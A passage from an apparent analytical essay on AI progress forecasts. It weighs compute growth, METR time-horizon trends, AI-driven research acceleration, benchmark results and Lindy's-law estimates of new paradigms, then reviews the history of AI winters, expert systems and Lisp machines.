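The basic model leaves out research staff and assumes that only experiments limit progress in algorithms. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add staff, whose number at OpenAI had been growing 1.6-fold a year. Halving the growth of computing power then slows the time horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%, so a 7-month doubling time becomes about 13 months. The result barely changes because staff numbers grow slowly compared with computing power.

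The result could change a great deal if AI does the research. Suppose AI systems supplied most of the research labour, making its effective amount grow tenfold a year, and computing power had been growing fourfold a year. With the appendix's other numbers, halving the growth of computing power would slow the time horizon's growth by only 28%. The time horizon would still grow slightly faster than it did when people did all the research and computing power was growing at its full rate. This calculation assumes that more labour can partly make up for fewer experiments. If it can't, the AI systems doing the research would spend their time waiting for chips, and the original result would still hold.

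Whitfill and colleagues state that their model excludes research that accelerates itself. The evidence for that exclusion has since weakened. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that the recent pace of improvement was roughly twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing research and observed no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. METR also calculated that OpenAI's pretraining loss, the error its base models make in predicting text, has fallen much faster since early 2026.

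Outsiders can't check the Anthropic result properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The result also doesn't show what would happen in a shortage of computing power. Anthropic's spending on computing power was growing fourfold a year during the acceleration, so AI researchers may have sped up progress only because they had more and more chips to work with.

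### A faster trend than the model assumed

METR has also revised the trend the model relies on. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) uses more tasks, including twice as many that take a person eight hours or longer. The doubling time for 2019 to 2025 is still 196 days, but it falls to 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, doubling every six months, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). So the time horizon has recently doubled about twice for every doubling of computing power, whereas the two grew at almost the same rate over the whole period that Whitfill and colleagues studied. A model in which the ratio of their growth rates is constant can't explain this change.

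The faster pace could be limited to certain kinds of work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures, which mostly concern programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in those fields automatically, which suits reinforcement learning. Another test, in which models could not use external tools, showed no acceleration, possibly because developers had not focused reinforcement learning on such tasks. If reinforcement learning did cause the speed-up, the faster pace could also be temporary, because developers can increase the computing power used for it faster than their total computing power only while it takes up a small share of that total.

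Part of the speed-up may also come from the way METR measures difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that a task that takes a person 30 minutes is hardly more difficult for AI than one that takes 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Leading models passed through this easy range during 2024, so it cannot explain the pace since then. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a time horizon of about an hour, and a year later the leading model's was 12 hours, which is a doubling every three to four months.

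These estimates are becoming less precise as models improve. METR regards measurements above 16 hours on its older tasks as unreliable (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*), and METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that the abilities involved are getting harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). The trend is more robust than the individual figures. When ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people need for each task, the doubling time changed by less than 10%, although a systematic error in those human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 (*Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*).

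The new figures change the forecasts mainly by moving the starting point. A working month is about 170 hours, fewer than four doublings from 12 hours. Counting from February 2026, AI would reach month-long tasks in early 2027 at the 89-day pace and in the first half of 2028 at the old 7-month pace. The slowdown in OpenAI's 2025 projections begins only around 2028, so the model's date of 2033 for one-month tasks at 50% reliability is probably too late. A slowdown would instead delay harder milestones, such as tasks that take a person a year.

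Newer spending plans matter less, because they mostly agree with the old ones for the next two years. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI expected its data centres to grow from 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity in 2025 to a "low double-digit" number in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, capacity would grow 2.5-fold a year, and computing power would grow faster because chips keep getting more efficient. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing power in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Neither figure covers the period after 2028, when the model's delays begin.

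The effect of a later slowdown depends on which trend is correct. In the model, Nesov's drop from 3.55-fold to 1.4-fold growth makes each doubling take 3.8 times as long. A doubling time of 7 months would become 26 months, which is a stall by ordinary standards. A doubling time of 89 days would become 11 months, and AI would still be improving quickly.

### Chips and money in late 2026

The world's supply of AI computing power is still growing very fast, though more slowly than before. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. But Josh You finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023. If sales keep growing at that rate, growth in the total will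 eventually slow to match. It may already be close, since Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the latest year.

Li's larger figure, 4.6-fold, is for the capacity to run AI agents, which has grown faster than raw computing speed. Whitfill and colleagues' model omits this capacity because it counts only training and experiments. AI models that reason at length before answering can use extra capacity to get better results, so progress may slow somewhat less than Whitfill and colleagues' model implies.

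The largest AI developers have kept increasing their computing power faster than the world total by taking a bigger share of it. At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 15% to 20% of the AI computing power in operation. Epoch AI gives an example in which they start from 20% and quadruple their computing power every year while the world total triples. They would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five, after which they could grow little faster than the total.

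For the quadrupling to continue after that, the industry would have to more than double its spending on chips and data centres every year, even with better chips. Spending was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. If it were $1 trillion in 2027 and doubled annually, it would reach $16 trillion in 2031, or roughly 15% of current world output. Epoch AI thinks such growth would be possible only if AI had begun to speed up the economy dramatically.

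Companies have nevertheless committed to years of further building. In April 2026, according to Epoch AI, Anthropic signed contracts with Amazon and Google for several gigawatts of extra capacity. OpenAI had signed with Amazon in February and with Google the year before. Anthropic's new capacity will arrive over several years, so these contracts don't mean that annual spending will keep multiplying. The building boom has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they spend more than their businesses bring in. They can cover the difference from savings or by borrowing, but further growth then depends increasingly on what lenders and shareholders will accept.

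Demand for AI gives investors a reason to keep funding it. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) finds that demand for AI-generated text appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. Chip rental prices rose by about 30% in early 2026. Anthropic's annualised revenue went from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of the year and was reportedly approaching $45 billion by May. This growth is the best evidence so far against Nesov's assumption that AI won't be a transformative commercial success before about 2029. But $45 billion is still small compared with the industry's annual spending.

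### The case for growth until 2030

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, concludes that the growth in spending and computing power can continue until the end of the decade. The report estimates that computing power has grown 4- to 5-fold a year. Five more years at that rate would produce models trained with about 1,000 times the computing power of those in 2025. The hardware for one such model would cost about $200 billion, close to 1% of American GDP.

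The report considers each likely obstacle and finds none that must stop growth before 2030:

- **Money.** Leading developers' revenue had been tripling every year, which would bring it to hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030. If AI raised productivity across the economy, it would be worth trillions.
- **Data.** High-quality human text may run short, but developers can add images and video, and models can generate their own practice material for reinforcement learning.
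- **Electricity.** The largest training runs will need gigawatts of power. Developers can spread a run over several data centres so that no single site has to supply it all.
- **Chips.** A leading training run used only about 2.5% of the world's AI computing power, so individual runs could grow faster than the total.

Epoch AI forecasts only that the trend can continue. It accepts that a loss of investor confidence, tight regulation, or shortages of chips or energy could still slow growth earlier.

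The report's figures also imply a limit on the growth of training runs not long after 2030. It forecasts that the world's AI computing power will grow 2.3-fold a year. If the largest training run starts at 2.5% of that total and grows 4- to 5-fold a year, it would take up all of it within five to seven years, between 2030 and 2032. Developers would have to slow down before that, since they also need chips for experiments and for serving customers. Nesov's date for the slowdown is only a few years earlier.

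The larger disagreement is about what happens after the growth of computing power slows. Epoch AI sees no reason to expect progress to stall then. Even if annual spending stopped rising, companies would keep adding chips to the ones they already had, each new generation would be faster, and researchers would go on improving algorithms. Nesov's figure of 1.4-fold a year is the growth rate of the largest system that a fixed budget can buy. In the first years after spending levels off, the total stock of chips could grow considerably faster than that, because most of the old ones would still be running.

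## The view that any stall would be short

Some people expect no long stall because they think present methods will reach AGI. Others accept that AGI may need a new paradigm but expect researchers to find one within a few years. The two claims need different evidence, because rapid gains on tests suggest that present methods work but show little about how long researchers would take to find new methods if the present ones stopped working.

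### Evidence that present methods are enough

The largest gains have come in mathematics. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of original problems with known answers, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of the Tier 4 problems, typically by turning the result of a small research project lasting several weeks into a question. The best score rose from about 5% at the tier's launch in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, achieved by GPT-6 Astra, as henry (2026) reports in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*. Epoch AI had warned that some of these problems might resist AI for decades.

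The two scores come from different versions of the test. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7 in June 2026. But scores had risen steeply on the original version too, where GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38% (Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). OpenAI paid for the benchmark and can see many of the problems, but GPT-5.4 Pro did no better on those than on the ones Epoch AI had withheld.

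AI has also helped to solve problems whose answers nobody knew. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified it the next day. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for AI solving a problem of this kind was about 2054 (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*).

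Success rates on open problems are much lower than the scores on FrontierMath. In October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had tried. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved, which is about 6% of all the problems it tried. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) gave five models 68 open problems, with $300 of computing per problem and no human help. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none. In a test by First Proof (2026), however, Astra solved seven of ten research problems that already had solutions of at most 12 pages.

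A success rate of a few per cent on open problems is still remarkable, since many professional mathematicians never solve a famous one. It is less clear how much the AI did alone. The Riemann proof took months of repeated work guided by an expert, while most of OpenAI's results came from a single prompt (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

These systems have not needed a new paradigm so far. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. But mathematics is unusually well suited to reinforcement learning, so progress on ordinary paid work is better evidence about AGI.

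The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The odds of success rose about 27-fold, from 1:39 to 1:1.4. Another 27-fold rise in the odds would take the score to 95%.

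Even a score of 95% would not amount to AGI, because freelance projects come with a written brief and don't test learning on the job. Skill in mathematics also evidently doesn't guarantee skill at other work, since GPT-6 Astra got nearly perfect results on Tier 4 but only about 21% on the index, half of Fable 5.2's score.

### Forecasts from people who expect AGI soon

Two founders of Google DeepMind expect AGI within a few years. Demis Hassabis said in October 2026 that it was two to three years away, down from three to five earlier in the year (Kanchwala, 2026, *'It's Soon'*). He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. One test he proposes is to train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. In November, Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a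 provisional estimate of 65% (Digg, 2026, *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*). Minimal AGI is his term for AI that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can, which is a lower bar than doing essentially all cognitive work.

Both men run or helped to build a company that gains from the belief that AGI is near, but their industry's recent forecasts have been fairly good. Todd compared predictions with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters (people with excellent records in predicting world events) and AI researchers had both expected much slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and things they expected within six months typically took six to 18. If Hassabis's forecast is off by the same factor of one to three, AGI will arrive between late 2028 and late 2035.

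This record is a good reason to doubt claims that progress has already stalled. It is weaker evidence against a stall around 2030, because the money and computing power behind recent progress were still growing quickly throughout those 18 months.

### Why a new paradigm might come quickly

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argues that a successor to language models would come quickly, partly because it could keep much of today's technology. He thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks, because the human brain is one, and will probably use deep learning. So the missing advance may be about as large as the transformer, or at most as large as deep learning itself.

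To estimate the wait for such an advance, Alexander uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue to last. The rule follows from one assumption. Suppose an approach leads its field for *T* years in total, and we happen to look at it at a random moment, after *s* years. The fraction of its life that has passed, *s*/*T*, is then equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The approach will last more than *t* further years if *T* is greater than *s* + *t*, which is the same as *s*/*T* being less than *s*/(*s* + *t*). A number picked evenly between 0 and 1 falls below *s*/(*s* + *t*) with exactly that probability, so

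P(more than *t* years left) = *s*/(*s* + *t*)

Setting this to 75%, 50% and 25% gives waits of *s*/3, *s* and 3*s*. Alexander dates the transformer to 2017, so *s* is 9 in 2026. That gives a 25% chance of an equally large advance within 3 years, 50% within 9 and 75% within 27. For deep learning, which he dates to 2010, *s* is 16 and the waits are about 5, 16 and 48 years.

Alexander emphasises the early end of these ranges. Lindy's law gives a 25% chance that the new paradigm will arrive within 3 to 5 years, by 2029 or 2031, which is about as soon as believers in present methods expect AGI. But it also gives a 25% chance that the wait will exceed 27 or 48 years, which would put the new paradigm after 2053 or 2074. Anyone who uses Lindy's law to justify the early figure has to accept the late one too.

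The tail is long because the rule's hazard rate falls as the wait goes on. The rate is 1/(*s* + *t*) per year, which for the transformer starts at 11% and drops below 6% after nine more years without a successor. With a constant hazard rate and the same median of nine years, the chance of waiting more than 27 years would be 12.5%, half the chance under the rule.

Alexander calls Lindy's law a useful upper bound, because he thinks other forces will bring the next paradigm sooner. His case for a short stall depends on those forces, since Lindy's law alone allows a very long one.

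### The choice of starting date

Alexander's own list of landmarks contains other dates he could have used. The results differ enormously.

| Most recent advance of the size required | Date | Age in 2026 | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training models to reason | 2024 | 2 years | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |
| Chatbots trained on human feedback | 2022 | 4 years | 16 months | 4 years | 12 years |
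| Transformer | 2017 | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Modern deep learning | 2010 | 16 years | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| Neural networks with several layers | 1967 | 59 years | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years |

Small changes to the dates make little difference. Counting deep learning from 2012, when a deep network won a major image-recognition contest, shortens the median from 16 years to 14. The choice of row matters far more, and Lindy's law provides no basis for that choice.

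The rule also predicts the wrong event, since the next advance as important as the transformer might make models cheaper to run without helping them learn on the job. It also assumes that people ask how long the transformer will last at a random moment in its life. That is doubtful, because people ask when they have particular reasons to think it is thriving or failing. Evidence about those reasons should count for more than the transformer's age.

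### One missing idea or several

Alexander's calculation assumes that one more advance will be enough to reach AGI. His list suggests that it won't be, since today's systems combine deep learning, the transformer, reasoning and training on human feedback, and would be much less capable without any one of them. One reader of Astral Codex Ten guessed that AGI was fewer than ten steps away, each about as large as reasoning.

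Suppose AGI needs two advances as big as the transformer, and the wait for each independently follows the rule with *s* = 9. If researchers can start looking for the second only after finding the first, the chance of having both within 3 years is about 4%, compared with 25% for a single advance, and the median wait rises from 9 years to 28. If they can search for both at once, the chance is about 6% and the median wait is 22 years.

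Several small steps would cause less delay than large ones. Advances like reasoning and training on human feedback often came while earlier methods were still improving, so AI might never visibly stall between them. Needing more than one new idea would therefore cause a long delay mainly if those ideas are large.

### More researchers and harder ideas

New ideas may get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Astral Codex Ten replies that fields also gain researchers, which usually keeps the time between advances roughly constant. In a simple model, that time is constant if each new paradigm requires *k* times as much total research as the field had done by the last one, and research effort grows exponentially at rate *g*. Total research to date then also grows at rate *g*, so it takes (ln *k*)/*g* years to multiply by *k*.

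The wait between advances stays constant only if research effort keeps growing. If *k* is 10 and the wait is seven years, as it was from deep learning in 2010 to the transformer in 2017, effort must grow about 39% a year. If that growth rate (*g*) halves just after an advance, the next wait is 10 years. If effort stops growing but doesn't fall, the wait is 27 years. These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody knows *k*, but they show why Alexander's reply is weakest in a stall caused by a shortage of money, when the number of researchers would probably stop growing.

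The gaps between the advances on his list aren't constant either. After 1967 they are 43, 7, 5 and 2 years. The shrinking gaps might mean that a much larger field now finds ideas faster, which would support his view. But the recent entries are smaller advances, and a list written in 2060 might leave some of them out. Alexander also expects AI systems to add to the research workforce, which could keep research effort growing after the number of human researchers levels off.

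### Ideas and computing power in reserve

In Alexander's most optimistic argument, an AI company has little reason to risk its lead on an unproven method while larger models keep getting better. If scaling stopped working, its researchers would spend a few months trying proposals they already had, and progress would resume from the point where the old method failed. Something like this may have happened in 2024, when many observers thought progress was slowing, and then training models to reason produced new gains.

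Reasoning was an easy case, though, because developers could add it to the language models they already had. Readers of Astral Codex Ten disagreed about whether continual learning would be as easy. One, citing Steven Byrnes, thought that nobody could turn a system trained to imitate people into one that keeps learning, and that nobody could predict how long an alternative would take. Another thought the obstacle was commercial, because a model that learned on the job would need a separate copy for each customer, and customers would have to start teaching it again after every upgrade. Companies that release new models every few months would therefore have little reason to build one. If that reader is right, a stall would remove the obstacle, because customers would no longer be waiting for a better model.

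There may also be fewer untried ideas than Alexander implies. LeCun and Sutskever already run well-funded companies that are looking for alternatives. The longer such companies search without success, the less likely it is that a good alternative is easy to find.

Computing power is a firmer advantage. Five years passed between the invention of the transformer and ChatGPT, and Alexander attributes most of that gap to scaling up. Today's developers already have enormous data centres, so a company that found a new paradigm in 2030 could train a very large model with it almost at once. This shortens what forecasters call development time, the period from a new paradigm's key idea to systems that lead the field. Abundant computing power also lets researchers test ideas at full scale even if they look unpromising in small experiments.

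The saving would be smaller for a method that did not suit existing chips or a system that had to learn by acting in the physical world, because that would require robots and time as well as computing power. If development took five years again, the 25% date for a paradigm the size of the transformer would move from 2029 to 2034.

### Where the three views part

People who think an idea is missing, people who expect growth in computing power to end, and people who expect any stall to be short could agree on nearly every current benchmark score and still give very different dates for AGI. Four disagreements explain most of the difference between their dates.

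Critics of present methods and optimists draw different lessons from past AI winters. The critics think researchers have repeatedly mistaken early success for a route to general intelligence. Optimists can point to the 1990s, when AI systems improved even though funding had fallen, and to the tens of billions of dollars that AI companies now earn.

They also disagree about how long new approaches take to succeed. Alexander expects a few months of confusion and then rapid scaling, whereas neural networks took decades to go from an interesting idea to the leading method. Which timescale is the better guide depends on how much of the old method a new one can keep.

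People also disagree about whether AI can do some of the searching itself. If present systems cannot come up with important new ideas, they may be unable to find the one that would give them that ability.

People also disagree about how likely funding is to fall and what would happen if it did. Nesov expects budgets to stop growing unless AI becomes far more valuable, while people with short timelines expect revenue to keep paying for larger systems. If funding fell, companies could abandon speculative research to protect the products that earn them money, or turn to it because scaling no longer gave them an advantage. Alexander's estimate of a few months of confusion depends on companies turning to speculative research.

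## What happened in the past AI winters

Most histories of AI count two winters. They date the first from about 1974 to 1980, and the second from around 1987 to anywhere between 1993 and the early 2010s. The evidence for the second is strong, since funding and interest both fell and took years to recover. The first is doubtful because the number of people interested in AI grew quickly throughout the 1970s, even though British funding collapsed and some American laboratories lost funding.

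The difference affects forecasts, because two six-year winters would suggest that the next one will be brief, while a single 25-year winter would suggest that it will be long.

### Machine translation after 1966

The earliest collapse hit only one branch of the field, machine translation. American agencies began funding this research in the 1950s, largely to read Russian documents. In a public demonstration in 1954, a computer translated 49 carefully chosen sentences using a vocabulary of 250 words, and researchers predicted rapid progress. Ordinary text proved far harder for computers to translate, because many words have several meanings and choosing the right one requires knowing what the sentence is about.

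In 1964 the US government set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), seven scientists led by John Pierce of Bell Laboratories. Its 1966 report found that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation. The committee recommended basic research on language and better tools for human translators. Sponsors had spent about $20 million on machine translation by then. They stopped funding it, and many of the researchers had to find other careers.

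ALPAC ended a line of research without causing a general winter, because the rest of AI was booming. In Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh writes that the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), the military agency later renamed DARPA, reportedly spent more on AI in the 1960s than the rest of the world combined. Most of that money went to MIT and Stanford.

### The Lighthill report

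In 1972 Britain's Science Research Council asked Sir James Lighthill, an eminent applied mathematician, to review AI research. According to Haigh, the council wanted a reason to withdraw funding from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, the country's most important AI centre.

In his 1973 report, Lighthill approved of practical automation, such as programs that read printed characters, and of computer models of the brain. He opposed work meant to unite the two in a general science of machine intelligence, including most robotics research.

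His main technical objection was the "combinatorial explosion". A program that plans by trying out sequences of actions has to consider more of them with every step it looks ahead. With 10 possible actions at each step, there are 10,000 four-step plans and 10 billion ten-step plans. Methods that worked on toy problems would therefore fail on realistic ones unless somebody gave the program enough detailed knowledge to rule out most possibilities. John McCarthy, who founded Stanford's AI laboratory, later replied that researchers had recognised this problem from the beginning.

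The British government stopped supporting AI at most universities, and research continued at only a few, including Edinburgh, Essex and Sussex. This funding winter lasted about ten years, until large-scale funding returned in 1983 with the Alvey programme, which had £350 million to spend on computing research.

The report's influence in the United States is less clear. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of American government support for computing, says the report led the Department of Defense to set up its own review panel. DARPA then moved money from robotics to projects with definite military goals, which hurt the Stanford Research Institute, where researchers had built the robot Shakey. But Saul Amarel, who later ran DARPA's computing office, said Lighthill's report had no effect in America.

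### The limits Congress put on military research

Histories also blame the Mansfield Amendment, a law that restricted military spending on research. The amendment, Section 203 of the U.S. Congress' *Public Law 91-121* (1969), dated 19 November, barred the Department of Defense from funding any research project without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". The National Research Council gives the correct year for the law, but Haigh gives 1973.

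The law had little direct effect on AI. Mansfield asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits government spending for Congress, to find out how the military had applied it. GAO's *Implementation of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act* reports that the Army, Navy and Air Force reviewed about 6,600 basic research projects and disqualified 434. The Navy, for example, dropped a study of how to prevent tooth decay, on the grounds that most sailors didn't serve long enough to benefit. The disqualified projects accounted for only about 2% of that year's research money. ARPA, which paid for most American AI research, disqualified none of its projects.

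Ordinary budget cuts mattered more than section 203, at least in the Air Force. In a statement that the American Institute of Physics (AIP) published in 1970, the Air Force said that the projects it might have to question under the law were worth far less than its budget cuts, so it had used the law mainly to decide which programmes to cut.

The strict rule was also short-lived. In the next year's act, the U.S. Congress required contractors' independent research to have only a "potential relationship" to a military function to qualify for payment. But the National Research Council argues that the 1969 law and the political mood behind it had a lasting influence, because sponsors came to expect useful results sooner. In 1975, military funding for mathematics and computer science fell to its lowest level in two decades. George Heilmeier, who ran DARPA from 1975 to 1977, pressed AI researchers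 to produce something useful. The change may therefore have affected laboratories several years after Congress passed the law.

### The end of the speech-understanding contract

The last episode in the standard account began in 1971, when ARPA started a programme to build computers that could understand continuous speech. It committed $3 million a year for five years and intended to fund another five. The target was a system that could handle 1,000 words, spoken in a quiet room by a limited number of people about a restricted subject. Pierce, who had led ALPAC, also chaired a committee that advised against the programme.

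Five years later, Carnegie Mellon University demonstrated a system called Harpy that came close to the target and may have exceeded it. But nobody had settled in advance exactly how to test the systems, and some of DARPA's managers concluded that the programme had failed. Harpy depended heavily on built-in information about what a speaker might say, so it was much less useful than its score suggested. DARPA ended the programme without funding the second five years.

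The contractors demonstrated their systems in 1976, at the end of the first five years, although some accounts say that DARPA cancelled the contract in 1974. J. C. R. Licklider, the founder of ARPA's computing office, thought the project had met its main objectives and lost its funding because it had no conspicuously good device to show. If he was right, sponsors can withdraw money even when researchers make the progress they promised.

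### Was there a first winter?

Haigh argues that these events affected a few institutions while the field as a whole grew, contrary to the standard account of a general collapse. His main evidence is the membership of the Association for Computing Machinery's (ACM) AI group, which grew by about 23% a year from 1973 to 1978, up from about 19% a year from 1969 to 1973. By 1978, one in eleven ACM members belonged to the group.

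Other measures show the same pattern. Nearly 1,000 people registered for the main international AI conference in 1977. Books mentioned artificial intelligence increasingly often throughout the 1970s. That growth had stalled for a few years in the mid-1960s, which most histories describe as a golden age. In 1979 researchers founded the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI).

Some of this growth reflects the spread of computing in general. Haigh also reports that American universities awarded 2,388 bachelor's degrees in computer science in 1970–71 and 15,121 ten years later, an increase of about 20% a year. The AI group grew only slightly faster, so AI may not have become much more popular among people trained in computing. Still, there is no sign of the fall in interest that a winter requires.

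Haigh accepts that any slowdown in military funding was worst at the most famous laboratories. He thinks this explains why the decade has such a bad reputation, because people from those laboratories were the most likely to give keynote speeches and write memoirs. The robotics engineer Hans Moravec, for example, recalled DARPA staff talking about teaching researchers a lesson by cutting contracts worth $2 million a year to almost nothing.

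Losses were uneven even among the elite laboratories. The National Research Council finds that DARPA's AI funding for Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford hardly fell, although the agency demanded more progress reports and more tangible results. SRI lost much more. Because inflation was high in the 1970s, even a grant that stayed the same in dollars paid for less research every year.

Haigh's argument is more convincing. Britain had a funding winter in the 1970s. In the United States, a few laboratories lost money or freedom, but the number of people interested in AI nearly tripled. Research also continued on expert systems, the technology behind the next boom. Stanford researchers built MYCIN, one of the first expert systems, between 1972 and 1980, almost exactly the years of the supposed winter.

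### How expert systems worked

Expert systems used if-then rules. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, the technology's leading promoter, believed that a few hundred well-chosen rules were enough to match a professional's decisions.

To build an expert system, a "knowledge engineer" interviewed a specialist and wrote down candidate rules. In a simplified medical example, one rule might be that a patient with a fever and bacteria in the blood probably has an infection, and another that a patient with that infection and no allergies should get a certain drug. A separate program, the inference engine, combined the rules, using the conclusion of one as a condition of the next until it reached an answer. The engineer then tested the system on sample cases. When it gave a wrong answer, the engineer traced the chain of rules back to the mistake and asked the specialist how to correct it.

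MYCIN diagnosed bacterial infections with about 600 rules and was right in 69% of test cases, according to the Defense Media Network. Because its developers kept the rules separate from the inference engine, they could remove the medical knowledge and reuse the rest. Companies sold these empty systems, called shells, and customers added their own rules.

The best-known commercial success was XCON, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon designed for the computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). Customers could order DEC's machines in many configurations, and staff had to check that each order included compatible parts. XCON automated this check, using 480 rules in its first version. DEC said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. By 1985 companies around the world were spending over $1 billion on AI, mostly on their own AI departments.

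### Why expert systems failed commercially

Expert systems were brittle, meaning they worked well on the cases their designers had foreseen but could fail badly on others. A doctor who sees an absurd entry in a patient's record will suspect a typing error, but a program with rules only about infections will treat it as true. The National Research Council also cites McCarthy's argument that a small advance in knowledge or change in practice could make a system obsolete.

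Expert systems also couldn't learn. A new employee at DEC would learn the details of a new product by working with it, but XCON needed engineers to add or change rules by hand. This became harder as a system grew, because a new rule could alter the effect of existing ones. A system with 480 rules contains about 115,000 pairs of rules, and one with 4,800 contains about 11.5 million. In most pairs the rules don't affect each other, but engineers have to find the pairs in which they do.

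Maintenance was therefore expensive. Haigh reports that by 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems and the software they depended on. DEC could probably afford this, since even at $150,000 per person a year, the team would cost about $9 million, less than a quarter of the savings it claimed. But a company that hoped to save $2 million a year couldn't justify even a quarter of that team. Companies that had bought the software to depend less on experts also had to hire AI specialists, whose scarcity pushed up their wages.

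Hype alone cannot explain why expert systems failed. Haigh compares them with relational databases, which store information in linked tables. Both began as disputed academic ideas, and startups with close ties to universities sold both as software in the 1980s. Databases, which ordinary companies could use without hiring a team of researchers, became standard in business and made Oracle one of the world's most successful companies.

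The largest attempt to fix brittleness was Cyc, a project Doug Lenat started in the 1980s to write far more rules, covering the everyday knowledge that specialists' rules take for granted. He estimated that this would take about 2,000 person-years of work, after which the system could learn the rest by reading. Cyc now has 30 million rules, but it never reached that point, partly because its developers could not make such a large body of knowledge consistent. Adding many times more rules did not produce general intelligence, and critics of present methods expect a similar failure from larger language models. The comparison has limits, since people wrote Cyc's rules by hand, whereas language models learn from data.

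Expert systems survived as a useful but ordinary technology. During the 1990s, companies used similar rule-based programs under the name "business logic". The National Research Council cites a 1997 review that counted more than 12,000 stand-alone expert systems in use and put the North American market at about $250 million a year.

### Lisp machines

The market for specialised AI computers collapsed first, in 1987. Most American AI researchers wrote in a language called Lisp, which ran slowly on the standard computers of the early 1980s. Two MIT spin-offs sold expensive machines with processors designed to run it. By 1987, general-purpose workstations from companies such as Sun Microsystems could run Lisp just as well and cost less. Buyers switched, and an industry worth about half a billion dollars lost its market within a year. Most of the companies that depended on Lisp had failed by the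 early 1990s.

Cheaper hardware made AI programs easier to run, so the collapse was not a failure of AI technology. But it wiped out some of the most visible AI companies just as customers were losing confidence in expert systems. DARPA had helped create the competing hardware. According to the National Research Council, the agency paid for the Stanford project that produced the first Sun workstation. It also gave universities money to buy workstations, and those purchases made up 80% of Sun's sales in its first year.

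### Strategic Computing and the Fifth Generation

Governments had paid for much of the boom, partly out of fear of Japan. In 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry set aside about $850 million for the Fifth Generation project, which aimed to build computers that could hold conversations, translate languages, interpret pictures and reason like people. Feigenbaum warned that Japan would overtake the United States in computing, as it had in televisions and motorcycles, unless the US government spent heavily on expert systems.

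DARPA announced its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983 and planned to spend $1 billion on it over ten years. The agency promised the Army a self-driving vehicle, the Air Force an electronic assistant for pilots and the Navy a system for managing battles. Its planners assumed that existing methods for vision, language and expert systems would be ready for large-scale use once computers became faster.

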